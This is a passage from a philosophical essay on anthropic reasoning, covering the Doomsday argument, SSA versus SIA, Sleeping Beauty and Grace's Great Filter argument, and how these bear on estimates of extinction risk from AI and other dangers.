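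### Letting the reference class vary

Bostrom wants to reject both SIA and the Doomsday conclusion. He starts by replacing observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life. On his view, you should reason as if your present moment were a random sample from the moments in its reference class. As Bostrom and Ćirković explain, this class can change with what you know, so your moments before and after you learn your birth rank may belong to different classes.

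Bostrom's example of a machine shows how this could help. The machine makes either one man, who has a black beard, or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Before you look at your beard, you give each outcome 50%. You stay at 50% after seeing that it is black if your reference class then contains only moments at which someone knows that he has a black beard. Such moments are certain to occur on either outcome, and they make up the whole class. Similarly, if your present class excludes people who know that they live in the distant future, it isn't surprising that you are not one of them. Bostrom thinks that the Doomsday argument isn't compelling because you may draw the class this way, and arguably should, given the consequences of the alternative.

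This freedom has a drawback. If your beard had been white, you would have become certain that there were two men. So your confidence that there were two could rise to 100% or stay at 50%, but it could never fall. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, objects that views with this feature break a basic rule of probability: if you expect evidence to make you more confident on average, you should be more confident already. Bostrom would have to say that the rule doesn't hold for beliefs about who you are.

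### Can you do without your birth rank?

Bradley Monton defended Bartha and Hitchcock, and the others who gave this reply, in a different way. He agreed with Bostrom that the presumptuous philosopher is unreasonable, but denied that SIA leads to the philosopher's conclusion.

Monton notes that he was alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, for one particular minute on April 9, 2002. The short and long hypotheses agree about how many people were alive then, so they make it equally likely that someone would fit this description. But by SSA, he is a thousand times as likely to be that person on the short hypothesis as on the long one. He therefore gets the full birth-rank shift without using his birth rank. The physicists in Bostrom's story can do the same with some region where their two theories agree about the number of observers. This second shift cancels the first, so both theories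 stay at 50%.

Bradley (2005) replies in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* that Monton's argument relies on implicit knowledge of birth rank. This seems right in the human case, because someone who knows that it is April 2002, and that the hypotheses differ only about later centuries, knows that they are among the early humans on either hypothesis. It is less clear whether the reply works for the physicists, who know where they are relative to the things around them but not where that region comes in the history of the cosmos.

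If Monton is right about them, Bostrom has a new problem, because someone who accepts SSA with all observers as the reference class, and rejects SIA, would get only the second shift. They would then be as sure of the smaller universe as the presumptuous philosopher is of the larger one.

### Sleeping Beauty

A similar dispute arises over a puzzle in which researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin lands tails, again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, her confidence in heads should be 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, which is the answer SIA suggests. In 2004 Hitchcock gave a betting argument for 1/3. Suppose that Beauty bets \$3 on tails at even odds on Sunday and, as a halfer, is willing to bet \$2 on heads at even odds each time she wakes. If the coin lands heads,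 she loses \$3 and wins \$2. If it lands tails, she wins \$3 and loses \$2 twice, so she loses \$1 overall in either case. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, have serious doubts about Hitchcock's argument but offer a repaired version that also supports 1/3. Dieks argues that thirders should find the Doomsday argument ineffective and that halfers should expect doom soon. Some halfers try to avoid this by staying at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday, much as Bostrom's man stays at 50% after seeing his beard. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, considers a version with a coin toss on each day. These halfers must then base Beauty's confidence about Monday's toss, but not about "today's" toss, on the coin's fairness, and Ackermans finds no good reason for the difference.

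### Are the alternatives worse?

Adelstein argues that whatever is wrong with SIA, every other view has worse consequences. Suppose a device will destroy humanity if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, and otherwise we can expect a long future. If the two outcomes are our short and long hypotheses, Doomsday reasoning raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. Schwarz's device is similar, but here the number hasn't been drawn yet, so you can't explain the confidence as a discovery about a hidden fact. By the same reasoning, you should expect a hundred royal flushes in a row if nothing else could prevent a large enough future.

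SSA has its own presumptuous philosopher. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived before us and were just like us. SSA would make it very surprising that you were born so late, so a philosopher could tell the archaeologists that their data must be wrong.

SIA can make you equally sure of unlikely events in the past. If the universe could have become enormous only if some royal flushes were dealt a century ago, SIA implies that you should think they were dealt. Adelstein accepts this, because we often infer unlikely past events from what we see now, whereas it makes no sense to infer the result of a fair game from what will happen after it. I think this difference between the two principles gives SIA the advantage in the Doomsday case. Adelstein also points out that nobody should be completely sure of SIA. A philosopher who lost the bet with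 the physicists would have good reason to doubt the principle instead of betting again.

Adelstein's positive argument for the presumptuous philosopher is weaker. He imagines a vast number of eggs, one for each possible person, and asks whether all of them hatched or only a few million. He argues that if you hatched, you have strong evidence that they all did. This would clearly be right if you had spent a few seconds in the egg wondering about your chances, and he thinks those few seconds can't matter. But someone wondering in an egg already exists, and could have learned that their egg would not hatch. Bostrom's point about the messenger was that we have never been in that position.

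Adelstein responds to the problem of infinity by accepting it. He thinks SIA gives you strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, and notes that some philosophers believe this on other grounds. This response might not suit Bartha and Hitchcock, because their simple calculation uses a finite pool of possible people, and they had to give up countable additivity to say anything about an infinite one.

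Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that, setting aside beliefs that are really about what the world is like, reason never dictates how confident you should be about which observer you are. Both sides assume that it does. For Adlam, such degrees of confidence in practice only reflect your goals. In the case of God's coin, for example, if you want to maximise the total winnings of everyone God creates, you should bet as if tails were 99% likely, because a thousand people would collect on tails and only ten would lose on heads. If you care about average winnings instead, you should bet at even odds. On this view, neither the existence shift nor the birth-rank shift is compulsory, so Leslie cannot insist on the second while refusing the first.

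## Can anthropic arguments tell us how likely extinction is, including from AI?

Suppose, for illustration, that you study AI and other dangers to humanity and decide that the short hypothesis is 10% likely. If you accept SSA with all humans as the reference class, your birth rank changes the odds from 1:9 to 1,000:9, which raises the probability to about 99%. In Bartha and Hitchcock's answer, the existence shift cancels this change, so the probability stays at 10%. You would need to learn more about the dangers themselves to improve that estimate.

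Even the 99% figure would not show which danger to worry about. Suppose 6 of your 10 percentage points come from AI, 3 from engineered diseases and 1 from nuclear war, and each would end humanity at a total of 200 billion people. Your birth rank is equally probable on all three, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, to about 59%, 30% and 10%, and AI still makes up six-tenths of the risk. A cause gets a bigger boost only if it would end humanity at a smaller total. A disaster that ended humanity at 100 billion people would get twice the boost of one that ended it at 200 billion, whether it was caused by AI or a plague.

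### If AI systems count as observers

This changes if AI systems belong in the reference class. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if technological civilisations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe might be more likely to be artificial than biological. Doomsday reasoning would then count against a future in which AI systems kill us and multiply, because that future would contain many observers.

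If the AI systems that replaced us would bring the total number of observers to 200 trillion, the 6 points for AI in the same 10% belong with the long hypothesis. Taking your birth rank into account then lowers the probability that AI replaces us from 6% to about 0.15%, and raises the combined probability of disease and nuclear war from 4% to nearly 98%. The earlier calculation gave 59% for AI, which is about 400 times as high, although the two calculations differ only in whether the systems count as observers and not in how dangerous they are. On Bartha and Hitchcock's answer, the probability that AI replaces us is 6% either way.

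An online essay, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, uses a similar comparison to reach the conclusion in its title. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) The essay describes two universes in which $10^{11}$ humans live and then build an AGI that kills them. In the first, the AGI is conscious and becomes $10^{50}$ conscious entities, while in the second it is not conscious. By Doomsday reasoning, you are $10^{39}$ times as likely to find yourself human in the second universe. SIA favours the first universe by the same factor, so if you accept both arguments, they cancel and you learn nothing about machine consciousness. That seems the better result, since it is hard to believe you could settle the question just by noticing that you are not a machine.

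Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, draw the much milder conclusion that your being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings. They also point out that your birth rank is larger in a broader reference class, which makes the forecast for that class more optimistic. But a class that includes AI systems could have a long future even if humans have a very short one.

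An AI system could also apply the argument to itself. *Will an AGI/ASI Adopt the Doomsday Argument* notes that if the number of AI models keeps growing exponentially, an AI that considers its place in the sequence may find that it is exceptionally early. It would then have the same reason to expect few successors that Leslie thought humans have.

### When you know the chance of disaster

*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) reaches Bartha and Hitchcock's result without a pool of possible people. It starts from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that if you know the objective chance of something, your confidence in it should normally equal that chance. If you know that a coin is fair, for example, you should be 50% confident of heads. The exceptions are cases where you have further evidence about the outcome, such as having already seen the coin land.

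Thomas argues that knowing who you are and when you live does not exempt you from matching your confidence to the chances. We know both whenever we toss a coin, and we still think our confidence should match the coin's chances. In Thomas's version of this principle, the chances fix your confidence when your evidence picks out exactly one person at one time in every possible world it leaves open.

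Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that humanity dies out after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance that it lasts for 100 quadrillion. You know you are the 70 billionth person. Exactly one person fits that description either way, so you should be 50% confident of early extinction. Before you learned your birth rank, then, you should have thought a long future a million times more likely than a short one. Thomas admits that this is "ridiculously" confident, but replies that someone with almost no idea of who or when they are is in a ridiculous position anyway.

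This is the same pair of shifts, but Thomas doesn't think Bartha and Hitchcock justified the first one. Thomas objects that their "just-so story" about a pool of possible people doesn't help with Sleeping Beauty, who wonders which day it is, not whether she exists. Even if the story were true, you might still be entitled to take your own existence for granted, in which case your existence could not be evidence for anything.

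Thomas's own principle implies that you should be almost certain of the outcome with 100 quadrillion people, despite its 1/2 chance, if those people would be a million widely separated copies of the same 100 billion. In that case, your evidence would fit a million people in that outcome. Thomas accepts this implication, though he finds it the least satisfying part of the theory.

The principle is easy to apply to a device that will destroy humanity if a random number generator produces 47, but nobody knows a comparable chance for AI. For such cases, Thomas asks what you mean when you call a disaster 10% likely. You might mean that it is 10% likely to someone who has no idea who or when they are. The Doomsday argument would then work, but we have little grasp of what is likely from that standpoint. Or you might be assuming that you live now, in which case you have already allowed for your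 place in history. People who estimate the risk from AI are surely doing the second, since they are thinking about systems that companies are building today. This is close to Dieks's point about ordinary forecasts. The Doomsday argument therefore gives them no reason to raise an estimate of 10%, though the estimate could still be a poor one.

### What other civilisations would tell us

SSA doesn't always lead to a Doomsday argument. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines that we know of a million civilisations that will have had 200 billion people each and a million that will have had 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of them, but we don't know which kind. If the reference class includes everyone in all of these civilisations, you are a thousand times as likely to be in any particular large one as in any particular small one. So if the probability that humanity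 is small starts at 10%, learning that you are human lowers it to about 0.01%. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion humans brings it back to 10%. The calculation is the same as Bartha and Hitchcock's, but with real aliens instead of possible people.

We don't know of any other civilisations, let alone how long they last. Bostrom says merely suspecting they exist does not cancel the argument. Your early birth rank would then be a reason to think a larger share of them are short-lived than you had supposed.

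How strong a reason it would be depends on how sure you were about that share. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives a formula. If $x$ is the share of civilisations that are short-lived, the probability that a random person is among the first 200 billion of their species is

$$P(\text{early} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1000 - 999x}$$

If you start out thinking every value of $x$ equally likely, the probability that humanity is short-lived rises from 50% to about 86%. If you favour middling values, it rises to 66%, and if you favour values near 0 and 1, it can reach 97%.

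The contrast is much greater if you start from a 10% risk. If you think $x$ is probably small, with a probability density of $9(1-x)^8$ and an average of 10%, the formula raises the risk only to about 11%. But if you think there is a 10% chance that every civilisation is short-lived and a 90% chance that none is, the risk rises to 99%.

The danger from AI could be of either kind. If survival depends on each species' politics and luck, some species will survive and others won't, and your birth rank may add little to your estimate of the risk. If it depends on whether any species can control machines much more intelligent than itself, the answer may well be the same for all of them. Someone who accepts SSA and takes this second view of AI should be very worried.

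### Grace's argument for a barrier ahead

SIA can lead to pessimism too. We see no sign of any civilisation that has spread across the stars, so something must usually prevent lifeless matter from developing into one. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. It might be in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in our future. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA makes a large filter in our future much more likely.

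Suppose we know that about one star in a billion produces a civilisation that spreads. On one hypothesis, only one star in a billion produces a civilisation that reaches our stage, and all of them spread. On the other, one star in a thousand does, but only one in a million of those civilisations spreads. The second hypothesis implies a million times as many people at our stage, so SIA favours it by a factor of a million. Even if you had initially given it only one chance in ten thousand, you would end up about 99% sure of it.

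Your birth rank doesn't cancel this, because it is your position among humans, and the two hypotheses differ in how many other species have reached our stage. Bartha and Hitchcock claimed a cancellation only for simple cases about the total number of humans. But if your existence favours a larger human population because of possible people, it is hard to see why possible people on other planets should not matter too.

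Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares SIA with two other principles. One is full non-indexical conditioning, proposed by the statistician Radford Neal, in which your only evidence is that someone, somewhere, has exactly your memories. Like SIA, it reliably raises the estimated risk of extinction. The other, SSA, usually raises the estimate too but gives different results with some parameters. Grace's summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, explains that SSA favours barriers only between stages of development that are at least partly in your reference class.

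Brewer and colleagues try to avoid the conclusion that life must be common. They split your evidence into the fact that someone with your exact memories exists and the fact that, out of everyone who exists, you are that person. With more observers, the first becomes more probable and the second less so, and the two effects cancel. Your existence then shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain at least one observer. But when they add a known birth rank, their method gives the full birth-rank shift, and it doesn't remove Grace's barrier either. If a civilisation that spreads has a thousand times as many people as one that doesn't, their method still favours the second hypothesis about the stars by a factor of about 1,000, because on that hypothesis nearly everyone lives at our stage.

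Grace also concluded that, if SIA is right, we should worry less about AI relative to other dangers than we otherwise would. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through the galaxy would presumably be as visible as a civilisation that spread, so it could not explain why the sky looks empty. Grace's argument therefore gives us more reason to worry about dangers that leave nothing visible behind, including an AI that kills everyone and then stays where it is.

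Someone who accepts SIA also has to consider simulations. A single civilisation that spread across the galaxy might be able to simulate far more people with experiences like ours than have lived in unsimulated civilisations at our stage. SIA would then favour the view that such civilisations exist and that we are in one of their simulations. This isn't reassuring, but it removes the reason to think that unsimulated civilisations usually face a late barrier.

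### Simpson's revival of the argument

In *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), the cosmologist Fergus Simpson tried to construct a Doomsday argument that works whether you accept SSA or SIA. He represents each civilisation as an urn and its people as balls, numbered in order of birth. Suppose you pour all the urns into one and draw a ball numbered $r$. If some civilisations are vastly larger than $r$, balls with that number make up only a tiny share of the total. Your draw is therefore evidence that the average civilisation is small.

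With the assumptions that Simpson makes about how the sizes of civilisations vary, the probability density for humanity's total $N$ is

$$p(N \mid r) = \frac{r}{N^2} \quad \text{for } N \ge r$$

This means that the probability of the total exceeding any number $N$ is $r/N$, so there is an even chance that fewer people will be born from now on than have been born already. Simpson takes $r$ to be about 100 billion and assumes 140 million births a year, which gives an even chance of the end coming within about 700 years. Allowing for uncertainty about $r$, the risk is about 0.2% a year, or 13% by 2100. The forecast is for the number of future observers on Earth, which Simpson does not limit to *Homo sapiens*. If AI systems replaced us and counted as observers, our replacement would not be the kind of ending Simpson forecasts.

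Simpson thinks SIA makes no difference because a large total number of observers can come from many small civilisations as easily as from a few large ones. This works only if, when civilisations are a thousand times smaller, there are a thousand times as many of them. If the number of civilisations instead depends on how many planets are suitable for life, larger civilisations mean more observers in total, and SIA's shift towards them exactly cancels the birth-rank shift against them. The second assumption is much more natural, because it is hard to see how the number of planets where intelligence evolves could depend on how long each civilisation later lasts. So Simpson hasn't shown that the doomsday argument survives SIA.

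Simpson's direct objection to the existence shift is better. If all you know about a lottery is that the numbers 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36 once came up, you shouldn't conclude that there have been many draws. You could conclude this if you had chosen those numbers in advance and then heard that they had come up. But nobody chose you in advance, so Simpson thinks your existence is no evidence of a large population. This is similar to Bostrom's point about the messenger.

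Simpson also challenges sceptics to explain why your place among humans should be typical in space but not in time. Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, replies that the argument has no predictive power because we have records of the past but not of the future. Simpson had already considered a similar case, in which you know how many people were born south of your birthplace but nothing about the lands to the north. The number to the south would still be a reasonable guide to the number to the north. So the lack of records from the future isn't enough to defeat the argument.

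### What survivors can learn from the past

People sometimes confuse the Doomsday argument with a claim about "anthropic shadow". A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it, so survivors may see too few asteroid impacts or giant eruptions in their planet's past and underestimate how often these happen. This claim is about the rate of past catastrophes and does not use birth ranks. In separate work, Thomas argues that a second effect cancels this bias, because our long survival is evidence that such events are rare. Suppose half of all planets often suffer deadly catastrophes and half rarely do. Most planets that still have observers will then be of the safer kind. With both effects included, Thomas thinks the historical record supports a rate close to the one we observe.

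### Anthropic arguments in current debates about AI

In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger akarlin (2025) applied the idea of anthropic shadow to AI timelines and China. The first commenter compared belief in such a shadow to believing that a God-given power of the soul protects our civilisation from extinction. This is a fair complaint against anyone who expects good luck to continue because observers always find that they have survived so far, since they would find that even if they were going to die tomorrow.

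*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a more careful use of anthropic reasoning. People often argue that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce something similar. But we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if this happened on only one Earth-like planet in $10^{1000}$. Carl Shulman and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that this problem does not cripple the argument, partly because octopuses, crows and elephants also evolved traits related to intelligence. The argument concerns whether people can build such systems, not whether the systems would kill us.

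*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a joke version of the Doomsday argument, counts 44 earlier mentions of the argument in 16 years on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. It uses Gott's method to give even odds that the mentions will continue until 2041, and jokingly concludes that AI must be a long way off and we can relax. Simpson makes a related point seriously. Few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but this is no reason to expect an imminent apocalypse, and the same applies to the invention of chatbots, because you can always pick some recent event and find that you come soon after it.

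Estimates of extinction risk from AI usually come from people's judgement about the technology. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, personally thinks the chance of extinction within the next decade is greater than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50% but gives no time limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) calls such figures "guesstimates" because there are no historical precedents or even close analogies for them. It lists expert estimates ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). In March 2026, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

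If you treated these figures as prior probabilities of the short hypothesis and applied SSA, 5% would become 98%, 10% would become 99% and 50% would become 99.9%. Most of the disagreement between the experts would disappear, although none of them had learned anything about AI. On Bartha and Hitchcock's answer, the figures don't change, and the experts still have to find out who is right by studying the systems and what people do with them. The answer works the same way for any of these estimates, so it doesn't commit Bartha or Hitchcock to a view about how dangerous AI is.
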